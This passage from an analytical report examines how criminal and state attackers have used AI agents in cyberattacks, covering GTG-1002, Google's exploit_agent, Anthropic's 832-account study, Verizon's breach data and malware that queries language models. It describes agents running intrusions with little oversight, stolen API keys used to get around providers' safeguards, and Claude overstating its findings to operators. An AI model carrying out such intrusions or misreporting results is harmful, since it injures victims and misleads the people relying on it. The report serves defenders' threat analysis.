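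Critics also objected that the attackers had used ordinary tools. Beaumont called the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools.

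Anthropic agrees about the tools, and reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing software and developed little malware of its own. The disagreement is over whether GTG-1002's campaign was a new kind of attack even though it used no new technique. Somebody normally has to run those tools, read the output and decide what to try next, but here Claude did most of that. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also said that it still needed a human operator, which is why Anthropic had not called it "fully automatic or fully agentic".

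Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that the attackers had gained speed and scale but questioned whether this would lead hackers to choose language models over other automation. She also found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they were likely to be caught, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The security researcher known as the Grugq made a similar point more drily. These doubts are about who the attackers were and what they wanted, so they have little bearing on how much of the work Claude did.

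TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A commercial motive is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

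By Anthropic's own figures, few of the intrusions succeeded. If a "handful" means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. Some coverage obscured this, and even CyberScoop's generally careful article begins by saying that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations. It is hard to judge whether one in seven is poor for a spying operation without a similar figure for human teams, and Anthropic interrupted the campaign. The 80 to 90 percent figure is the AI's share of the work, including work that led nowhere, and not a success rate.

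Later cases have weakened some of these criticisms. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that publicly available frameworks now reproduced much of its scaffolding. That evidence comes from the same company, but Google has since reported similar activity. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes one attacker that used a multi-agent system during an intrusion against the American aerospace sector and another that used a customised agent platform to scan organisations across Asia. Both used openly available frameworks.

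It now seems clear that agents can carry out multi-step intrusions, and that more than one group can get them to try without unusual luck. But the more specific complaints about the 2025 report still stand. No later case shows whether Claude did 80 percent of GTG-1002's tactical work or a very different share.

### The six-hour credential theft campaign

On 8 September 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, described a campaign with much less human involvement while it ran. The case came from investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An attacker, probably after money, used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours.

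SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who first broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used them to set up agents that scanned for targets and collected credentials. The agents followed instructions written in advance and handled errors themselves. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's network addresses.

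The agents issued the commands and read the results. They chose many of the small steps, especially when something went wrong, but followed prepared instructions for the general course. A person had already carried out the most obvious escalation, the break-in that gave the agents a place to work from. Everything after the launch seems to have been approved in advance. "No human in the loop" therefore describes the scanning and collecting reasonably well, but not the whole attack.

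The building phase is a clearer change from GTG-1002. Klein had called building GTG-1002's framework the most labour-intensive part of that operation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker in this later case used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run the campaign, all within the six hours. The comparison isn't exact, because GTG-1002's framework had to support long intrusions into chosen organisations, while this one repeated a narrower job many times. Someone also had to write the prepared instructions, and may have done so before the six hours began.

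Google's researchers were struck by how quickly and independently the agents could combine existing hacking techniques, according to CyberInsider. They did not think the attacker had found a new one. The same Google report describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Gemini, Google's AI model, to design an agent for the early steps of an intrusion, but got no further than trying to build it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

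Press accounts differ on what Google had not observed as of September, and the difference became important two months later. SiliconANGLE writes that Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not observed pipelines that both discover and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) without human help.

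### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a system that it named exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed server. The system watched for security fixes to popular web software, worked out which flaw a fix had repaired, wrote code to exploit that flaw and ran it. It could launch an attack without asking for approval or further instructions, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). The server also held data from victims, and its records pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

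Accounts differ on how much of the attack was automated. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but he also quotes Google's own sentence, which refers to the automation of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access.

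Vanderlee's description ends once the attacker has broken in. At Marlow Kitchens, everything from the search for passwords to the ransom demand would still be to come. The server did contain scripts for some of these later steps, such as exploring a network and guessing passwords. But it isn't clear from the scripts whether an agent or a person ran them, or from the stolen data who took it. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, cautiously described the finding as a system set up to go from a published fix "to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step".

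Google's claim holds up well against the four questions for that part of an attack. The system issued the commands, moved on to the next step and read the results. Nobody had to authorise the change from studying software to attacking a website, whereas GTG-1002's operators had kept that decision for themselves.

People still built exploit_agent, connected it to AI models and left it running. A Russian comment in its settings explains how to set it up, so the developer expected a person to use it, even if it could run without supervision. Google inferred from such comments that a Russian speaker had probably developed or operated it, but did not name a group or state.

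In one respect, exploit_agent was less independent than GTG-1002's system. It did one kind of job, in what appears to have been a fixed order, while Claude, in GTG-1002's system, had to find its way through unfamiliar networks and decide what was valuable there. But GTG-1002's operators sometimes stopped Claude, and whoever ran exploit_agent never stopped it. A single scale of autonomy would hide the difference between how much an AI has to work out and how often people stop it.

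Riley presents the November report as a reversal of Google's position in September. That is right if Google had said that it knew of no fully autonomous pipelines. But if Google was referring only to zero-days, as CyberInsider reports, exploit_agent does not contradict the earlier statement, because it attacked flaws that vendors had already found and fixed. A published fix gives an agent a large clue about where to look, and Google suggested that attackers may find working from fixes more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws.

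### The doubt about end-to-end attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, was more sceptical early in the year. As TechInformed reported, it said that AI was automating more parts of cyber attacks but that systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. It cited research in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. It also said that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported".

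This was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time, and it matches what Anthropic had said about Claude's false findings. Later events have made most of it out of date. At Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to keep track of a long operation and get past obstacles that nobody had set up for them. In the six-hour campaign, agents recovered from errors during a real crime. GPT-6 Astra's success in AISI's Zero Energy network is similar evidence.

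AI can therefore carry out a long sequence of steps, but none of the three cases is a criminal operation in which AI chose a victim, broke in, stole the data and collected the money with nobody involved after the launch. The Hugging Face intrusion was autonomous from start to finish, but nobody had planned it as a crime. The six-hour campaign was a crime, but the attacker made the initial break-in. In exploit_agent's case, the automation that Google described ended with access to the victim's system.

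### The decisions people keep

In most of the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI directly executed or orchestrated the attack. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which were also the first and last decisions in GTG-1002's campaign.

Operators have a practical reason to keep human approval points. A model can find out whether a password opens a server by trying it, but it can't learn from the network which ministry a spy service cares about or how much attention a gang can safely attract. Google also found that agents running without restrictions leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. A spy who wants to stay hidden for months has more reason to approve each serious step than a criminal who plans to leave the same day. That may be part of why GTG-1002 kept its approval points and the later criminal systems had fewer.

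But choosing a target can be a loose form of control. GTG-1002's operators entered the names of organisations, while GTG-10007's reconnaissance system started from broad sectors and used what it found in each round to add targets to the next. The operator of exploit_agent seems to have preferred certain kinds of French websites, but which of them it could attack depended on the software they used. In the last two cases, a person chose the category and the system found the individual victims, much as GTG-2002's scans did in 2025.

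People may also choose targets by deciding where to spend their own time. GTG-10007 aimed its AI workflows at organisations around the world, but its members did hands-on work only against victims inside China.

People have kept decisions about money as well, in the cases where the public record shows who made them. GTG-50020 wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, through extortion or a sale. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates put a technology provider's stolen data on a public website to pressure the company into paying. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. AI can do much of the preparation for such decisions, as Claude Code did for GTG-2002. But someone still has to decide which offer to make and where the money should go, and criminals have an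 obvious interest in deciding that themselves.

Reviewing the stolen data is probably the easiest of these jobs to hand over to an agent, because the more data the agent collects, the smaller the share a person can check before approving it. GTG-1002's operators approved the final selection, but Claude had already sorted the material and written the summary they read.

How much of an attack AI carries out is also a poor guide to how much damage the attack causes. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates breached two software companies. In one breach, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. In the other, Claude mainly helped the attacker understand the company's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, and the attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. A software supplier holds its customers' data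 in one place, so an intruder who gets in can reach all of it, whether a person or an AI agent runs the attack.

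## How AI use is spread across the stages

Cases such as GTG-1002 and exploit_agent show what some attackers have done with AI, but not what most attackers do with it. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that attackers used AI at every stage of an attack, but about ten times as many accounts used it to write malware as to move through a victim's network.

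### How Anthropic counted

Anthropic found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigations. The sample probably over-represents busy attackers because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a weeks-long campaign leaves a fuller record than a single request for a script.

The team summarised what each account had done, picked out the separate actions and matched each one to a technique in version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Of these observations, 99% matched the part of ATT&CK that deals with company networks, and the rest matched the part on mobile phones.

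The team seems to have recorded each technique once per account, however often the attacker used it, rather than counting every command as an observation. Accounts had 16.7 observations on average, which is close to the 16 different techniques for which the median account used AI. If the team did count this way, an agent that used one technique to get into fifty machines counts the same as a user who asked about that technique once.

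The observations also include both writing code and running an attack. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, used most of the same accounts and explains that some people had the model write code for a technique, while others had an agent carry it out. A thief who asks Claude for a program that copies documents from a computer may therefore count under data collection, even if Claude never connects to the victim's computer. The figures show which stages attackers wanted help with, but not whether a person or the model issued the commands.

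### Mostly preparation

The table lists some of the uses Guru and colleagues found. The rows overlap because one account could use AI for all of them.

| What the attacker used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion (avoiding detection by any means) | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
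| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement appears in only 54 accounts. Because the observations include code-writing, 54 is best read as the maximum number in which Claude itself moved through a network, as far as Anthropic could see.

Lateral movement also makes up 0.7% of the observations. This figure is easy to confuse with the 6.5%, but it measures lateral movement's share of all the recorded help, not the share of accounts that used AI for it at least once. Suppose the study had covered just two accounts. One user got help with 18 techniques, two of them for lateral movement, and the other got help with two techniques for making malware. Half of the accounts would have used AI for lateral movement, but only 2 of the 20 observations, or 10%, would concern it.

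Comparing a share of accounts with a share of observations is misleading. Malware was found in 67.3% of accounts and lateral movement in 0.7% of observations, which makes malware look almost a hundred times as common. When both are counted by account, the figures are 560 and 54, or about ten to one.

Shares of observations also depend on how finely MITRE has divided each tactic. ATT&CK listed 64 techniques under defence evasion, including those for mobile phones, and the team observed 32 of them. An attacker who tries several ways of hiding the same program can therefore add several observations. Lateral movement, exfiltration, privilege escalation and impact (such as locking a victim's files) together make up 8.7% of the study's observations. This low share suggests that attackers rarely sought AI help late in an attack, but it partly reflects how MITRE organises its catalogue.

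Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI for account discovery rose by 8.9%. Account discovery means finding out which user accounts exist in a system, usually after breaking in. AI use for automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while AI use for phishing fell by 8.6% and for developing malware and other tools by 12%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, concludes that attackers are increasingly using AI in the later stages of an attack.

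The full study more cautiously calls the shift "subtle". Guru and colleagues measure these changes in "occurrences" but don't say whether they compared raw counts or shares, or how many accounts fell into each half of the year. With changes of this size, counts and shares could move in opposite directions. Suppose 380 accounts fell into the first half and 452 into the second, and account discovery appeared in 200 of them and then 218. The raw count would have risen by 9%, but the share of accounts would have fallen from 53% to 48%. All four published changes fit a move towards work inside networks, but they are weak evidence of one by themselves.

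About 666 of the 832 accounts (80%) misused Claude Code, but this doesn't mean that an agent ran 80% of the attacks. Even if all 54 accounts with lateral movement used Claude Code, more than 600 others had access to the same agent and have no recorded lateral movement. Some of those agents may have scanned or broken into systems without going further, while others just wrote programs.

### How the risk score works

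Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem, what other intelligence links them to and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also up to 35, covers how much the model could help with the harm the user asked for, and how easily the user's way of reaching the model allows automation. It has nothing to do with weaknesses in a victim's network.
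- Impact, up to 30, covers the actual or possible consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because the attack fails if any one factor is missing. Anthropic instead wanted to know which users its staff and other defenders should worry about, some of whom have only part of an attack ready.

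Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code to write ransomware for the attack on Marlow Kitchens, and Anthropic finds no sign that anyone has used it yet. He gets 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Another user, whose clumsy attack has done a little damage, gets 15, 20 and 10. Adding the parts gives:

Ransomware writer: 25 + 30 + 0 = 55

Clumsy attacker: 15 + 20 + 10 = 45

To multiply them, each part first has to become a fraction of its maximum:

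Ransomware writer: 25/35 × 30/35 × 0/30 = 0

Clumsy attacker: 15/35 × 20/35 × 10/30 = 0.08

Multiplication gives the ransomware writer a low score until somebody uses his program, so the problem isn't caught early. Addition ranks him above the clumsy attacker and also flags a beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident. However, a high total doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed.

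The average account scored 46.8, while the 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4. Lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The most common activities, such as making tools and hiding them, were about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-scoring accounts. The study's central finding is that most attackers use AI to prepare, and the riskiest ones also use it inside the victim's network.

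The finding is plausible, since an attacker inside a network can usually do more immediate harm than one still writing malware. But it may partly reflect how the accounts were scored, because Guru and colleagues say they gave the highest risk weight to lateral movement and the theft of stored passwords. Some of the groups are also tiny. The study lists remote services, the ordinary means of logging in to another machine, among the techniques most typical of the riskiest attackers, yet fewer than 12 accounts used AI for them.

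Accounts using only the chat window scored about as high as the rest, which is slightly surprising because the vulnerability part of the score gives extra points for agentic coding tools and for direct connections from other software. The chat users must have scored higher on other parts, perhaps because Anthropic had first noticed them for their clearer intent or more serious consequences.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Nearly all of the increase must have come from accounts rated medium rather than low, because less than 1% of the 793 accounts (at most seven) in the 11 months of data that Anthropic gave to Verizon were rated high or critical. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

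### Why ATT&CK misses orchestration

Suppose two intruders in Marlow's network both list the machines, find the technician's password, log in to the payroll server and copy the files. One types every command himself over three days, while the other tells an agent to get the payroll and leaves it to work alone. An analyst using ATT&CK would record the same techniques for both.

Each technique in the catalogue describes a single action, so none of them covers orchestration, which is deciding what to do next. Defenders had little need for a separate entry while a person, or a script a person had written, always made that decision.

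The number of techniques an account uses AI for is only weakly related to its risk score. The group GTG-1002 used AI for 30 techniques across 13 tactics and got the maximum score of 100. Its number of techniques was nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar number and several low-risk accounts had more. Across the whole study, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

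Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the group's use of an agent to link the stages. The score alone doesn't establish this, because none of its three parts measures orchestration separately. A state-sponsored group with clear intent, serious targets and successful break-ins would have scored very high anyway. The investigation of the campaign, in which Claude chose and ran many of the steps, is much better evidence that orchestration distinguished this attacker from others.

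Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics and describe how an AI system makes decisions and links techniques. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. ATT&CK's October release includes AI-related techniques, but even a much longer list of techniques would not show who had linked them.

### What Verizon's breach records add

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 breaches that happened between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, drawn from sources that include police forces, insurers and security firms. Its figures on AI, however, come from Anthropic, so they can't independently confirm the 832-account study. They are useful because Verizon could compare what attackers asked an AI to do with how attackers actually got into organisations.

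Of 837 observations (not accounts) of AI-assisted techniques for getting in, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. In the breaches, attackers got in through phishing 16% of the time, the same as a year earlier. Exploiting flaws rose from 20% to 31% and became the most common way in.

Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. A gang can use a model to write fluent English, but that may not fool more employees. The comparison is fairly loose, because a share can stay level while the number of attacks grows, and the data leave out fraud against private individuals.

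The breach data can't show that AI caused the rise in exploitation. Verizon asks whether a victim would notice that an attacker had used AI. The company also expanded its data collection that year, including from large extortion campaigns. The breach records stop in October 2025, before most of the cases in which AI agents ran large parts of an intrusion.

Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. It counted how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools listed in ATT&CK already used each technique that attackers had sought AI help with. The median was 55. Under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

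Attackers were therefore mostly using AI to do familiar things, perhaps faster or on a larger scale. The Anthropic team could not have found an entirely new technique this way, though, because it sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing categories. A new kind of operation can also use familiar techniques, as the argument over GTG-1002's ordinary tools showed.

### The ledger of published attacks

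Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of attacks since 2023 in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and admits that he has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". By 17 November 2026 the ledger held 289 reports.

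| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Of the 92 attacks in which AI did attack work, it ran 25 on its own, and 67 are labeled semi-autonomous in the ledger. In the other 197 attacks, AI only assisted a person.

Each report in the ledger also has a grade for the quality of its evidence of AI use. In the 146 "confirmed" reports, an AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" reports, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected" and have thin or second-hand evidence, or only the attacker's word. Even when a report has a high grade, investigators may be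 unsure how much the AI did, including whether the attacker or the model chose the next step.

Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database. Outsiders therefore have to trust whoever investigated for most of the ledger, as they do for the individual cases.

The ledger comes with a warning that it counts published reports, which cover only the attacks that people noticed and wrote up. This could badly distort the 45% figure. If companies in 2026 published reports on every attack in which AI did attack work, but on only one in five of those in which it assisted, the 98 published attacks in the second group would stand for 490 real ones. The true share would then be 79 of 569, or 14%. Nobody knows the real publication rates, but a gang that used a chatbot to tidy up its emails is clearly less likely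 to get a report than a gang whose AI agents broke into a company overnight.

The mix of crimes in the ledger has also changed. All five entries for 2023, including a fake kidnapping, involve faked voices or faces, as do several from 2024. Such frauds involve no network for an agent to break into, so the zeros in the early years partly reflect the kind of crime people were reporting.

Even so, the shift that Klein's team saw during 2025 makes it almost certain that AI does attack work more often than in 2024. Miessler also keeps an index of 154 openly available programs for running attacks with AI agents. Twenty-six groups have used 14 of these programs in real attacks, and seven of the programs are linked to confirmed breaches. Guru and colleagues expect such scaffolding to become the main difference between more and less dangerous attackers.

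### Notable cases and ordinary ones

In the 832-account study, lateral movement is rare. In the ledger, AI did attack work in almost half of the attacks reported in 2026. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it describes. These findings can all be true because the figures are proportions of different things.

Suppose an AI company bans 1,000 accounts in a year, and 65 of them used AI inside a victim's network. The company then publishes its ten most striking cases, and eight of those come from the 65. AI use inside a network then appears in 80% of the published cases, compared with 6.5% of all the banned accounts. The company has not misled anyone as long as it explains how it picked the cases, as Anthropic did.

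The units also differ, so an espionage group with five accounts could appear five times in the study and once in the ledger. Lateral movement is just one stage, while the ledger's "attack work" column can include an attack because AI did earlier work, such as scanning for victims or breaking in.

Some of the gap may also reflect a real change over time. The study ended in March 2026, but the September cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026 and the ledger goes up to mid-November. Attackers had better models and more ready-made scaffolding in the later months, so in a new count of banned accounts, the share using AI for lateral movement might well be higher than 6.5%.

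The study is still the best guide to the ordinary attacker, because Anthropic did not choose the accounts in it for being remarkable. It suggests that, up to March 2026, most attackers who misused Claude wanted help with preparation. The ledger's 45% is the easiest of these figures to misuse. It is the share of attacks that AI helped to carry out among AI-assisted attacks that somebody thought worth publishing, so it may not hold for AI-assisted attacks in general.

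## Preparation: infrastructure, malware and exploits

The gang in the Marlow example had its servers, web address and malware ready before it emailed the clerk. A more ambitious gang might also have prepared an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to get into a system. All of this work happens without contact with the victim, and most attackers in the 832-account study wanted AI for it.

### Why this work suits AI

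A mistake inside a victim's network can lock an account or alert the security team, but a mistake during preparation only wastes some computing time. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing a working program each time it tries. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts works is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

In Marlow's network, the same arithmetic works against the intruder. If each attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, fifty independent attempts have a 92% chance of setting off at least one. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may keep making the same mistake, but failing in private is still much safer for the intruder.

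Retrying helps only if failures can be detected, and during preparation a computer can often detect them. It can check whether an antivirus product flags a file or whether an exploit gives access to a test machine. Claude's tendency to overstate its findings was a problem for GTG-1002's operators, but it does less harm here because testing exposes false claims. However, an exploit that passes the test may still fail in the attack, because the victim's machine may be set up differently and a security team may be monitoring it.

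The victim can't see this preparation, but an attacker who uses a commercial model reveals it to the AI company. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

### Servers and web addresses

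GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group behind the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, used AI for much of the work that system administrators did at Conti. According to Anthropic, the group's automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, then set up the hosting it used to send phishing emails. The group also kept its malware on disposable servers, from which victims' computers would download it.

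The group's human members mainly refined these workflows. The infrastructure supported operations against more than 20 organisations, including ministries, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Anthropic does not say how many addresses the agents registered or how much time they saved, so the case shows that a capable group trusted AI with this work, but not how much the group gained from it.

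Using an agent to set up servers could benefit attackers beyond saving administrators' wages. If the agent can set up a new server for each campaign, attackers have less reason to reuse an old one that defenders might recognise. They still have to pay for servers and addresses, though, and each purchase can leave a record.

AI can also help build the software that manages such infrastructure. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT27, a group linked to China, had used Gemini to speed up work on a program to manage a fleet of devices. Google inferred from the program's settings that the devices probably formed a relay network, which passes an attacker's traffic through several other machines to hide where it came from. This was advisory use, since Gemini helped write the program but did not run the network.

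### Stolen access to AI

Attackers who rely on AI agents need steady access to a model, just as they need servers. Companies that build products on a model usually connect to it with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

According to Anthropic, thieves who steal AI access can sell the working keys to other criminals or use computing power that somebody else pays for. Stolen access also hides their identity, because the AI company's records link the activity to the key's rightful owner.

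GTG-50020 wanted all three. When it got into an AI company's testing system, it took the working keys first. The attacker's system then switched automatically from its own keys to the stolen ones and used them for further attacks on the same company and on unrelated targets.

In the campaign that followed, against about thirty AI companies, a person chose the industry and the aim, while agents did much of the searching and testing. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased Claude model, without success. Anthropic says that the actor took the keys from customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems, but does not say how many of the companies lost keys.

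Other attackers have run whole operations on stolen access. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone against European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist spread the work across several keys to blend in with the owners' normal use.

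This also makes misuse harder to count. An AI company that counts by account may mistake one attacker for several innocent customers. If the company blocks one key, the attacker can switch to another.

Many keys are easy to find because developers leave them in public code or inside phone apps. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, targeted AI users by advertising cheap access to Claude. Its customers got a different model, and the software they installed stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

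Google has reported similar behaviour. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that attackers are stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing. Others open their own accounts in bulk. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups linked to China that used or tried out tools to register paid accounts automatically and to pool many accounts behind a single connection. Pooling lets a group share the cost and keep working if it loses an account.

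A stolen key normally gives an attacker the same model and safeguards that the customer had. That may be why some groups look for keys belonging to organisations with special permissions. Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models by targeting AI vendors, outside evaluators and members of trusted access programmes.

### Ransomware from an author who could not write it

The low-skilled ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report, whom the company calls GTG-5004, was based in the UK and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January of that year. A basic program that locks files cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

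Claude did the programming. Anthropic concluded that the seller did not seem able to write the encryption, or the parts that avoid detection, without it. The seller decided what to ask for, kept requesting improvements, packaged the results and found customers. The adverts said the products were for education and research only, though they were posted on a criminal forum.

Anthropic judged the ransomware capable and banned the seller's account. The case is good evidence that someone with little skill could produce a saleable program. But Anthropic names no victims and gives no sales figures, so the case doesn't show whether anybody used the program successfully.

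Skilled developers may also rely on a model to write malware. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but still left most of the programming to Claude. Copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus products, within two hours of Claude writing it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the developer may have been using the malware against victims. The developer could also have uploaded some copies to test them, although the uploads came from three countries.

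### Tools that rebuild themselves

After GTG-5004 sold a program, antivirus companies would eventually get a copy and update their products to detect it. GTG-5004 would then have to go back to Claude for a new version.

GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild its malware after each detection. Its toolkit included two families of Windows malware, a program that stole passwords saved in browsers, and tools for attacking phones. Each new version went onto the group's servers, ready for use.

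Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of detection back to defenders. New detections used to slow attackers down by forcing them to rebuild their tools. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

Part of this argument is sound. Many detections are static, meaning they recognise features of the file itself, such as a particular piece of code. Suppose a defender spends a day writing one. If a programmer needs three days to rebuild the malware, the attack is delayed by longer than the detection took to write, but if an agent needs only an hour, the defender has spent a day to delay the attack by an hour.

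The argument is much weaker against defences that look at behaviour. However often an agent rewrites a program that copies out mailboxes, the program still has to copy them out, and a security team can watch for that. Anthropic itself limits its claim about the threat to defences that rely on "static detections alone".

Attackers also need to know when they have been detected. An agent can test a file against the security products it has, but it may not learn that a security team has noticed the file on a victim's machine and is quietly watching. The group seems to have known that updated products might detect its malware, since some of that malware stopped victims' computers from receiving new detection rules.

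Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many rebuilds the agents made or how long each new version lasted, so it is unclear whether the group outpaced defenders. Defenders can also use AI to write detections faster, and running the loop on Claude exposed it to Anthropic, which shut the operation down. "In theory" is therefore a fair description of the claim. GTG-20006 probably reduced the work of maintaining its own tools, but Anthropic has not shown that this made more work for defenders.

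### Malware that consults a model

In all these cases, developers used AI before the malware reached a victim. The finished program contained no AI and would still have run if Anthropic had banned its developer. Other malware contacts a model while running and uses the answer to decide what to do. Google has reported both kinds.

| Malware | When AI was used | What AI supplied | What Google reported about its use |
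|---|---|---|---|
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Before the attack | Harmless filler code to hide the malicious part | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
| PROMPTFLUX | While running | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | While running | Scripts for searching, copying and locking files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | While running | Commands for collecting documents | Used against Ukraine |
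| QUIETVAULT | While running | A search for more passwords and keys | Used in real operations |
| PROMPTSPY | While running | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | No number of victims given |

CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM show how investigators can recognise AI-written code. In CANFAIL, the model apparently left comments noting that certain blocks of code do nothing. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which is irrelevant to its real job of downloading other malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the attackers asked for this padding to make the programs look innocent.

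PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw querying a language model in a real operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it sent fixed requests to an openly available model hosted on Hugging Face, asking for commands that would gather documents and information about the computer. Google found that the malware ran these commands without checking them and probably used stolen access to query the model.

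One version of the PROMPTFLUX malware was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour to evade antivirus software. In some samples, however, the programmer had switched off the part that replaced the old code with the new. Google concluded that the malware was still in development and could not yet break into anything.

Malware can use a model without being an agent. PROMPTSTEAL sent a model prompts that a programmer had written in advance, and it did not send back the results of the commands it received. An ordinary program with the same commands written into it could have stolen the same documents. The main advantage of using a model is probably that the malware file does not contain the commands, so antivirus software cannot find them there.

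PROMPTSPY comes much closer to an agent. It repeatedly sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, then carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini sends back. ESET, the security company that discovered it, had seen it use this ability to keep itself running. Google found that the attackers could supply other goals, so the same program might do different jobs on different phones.

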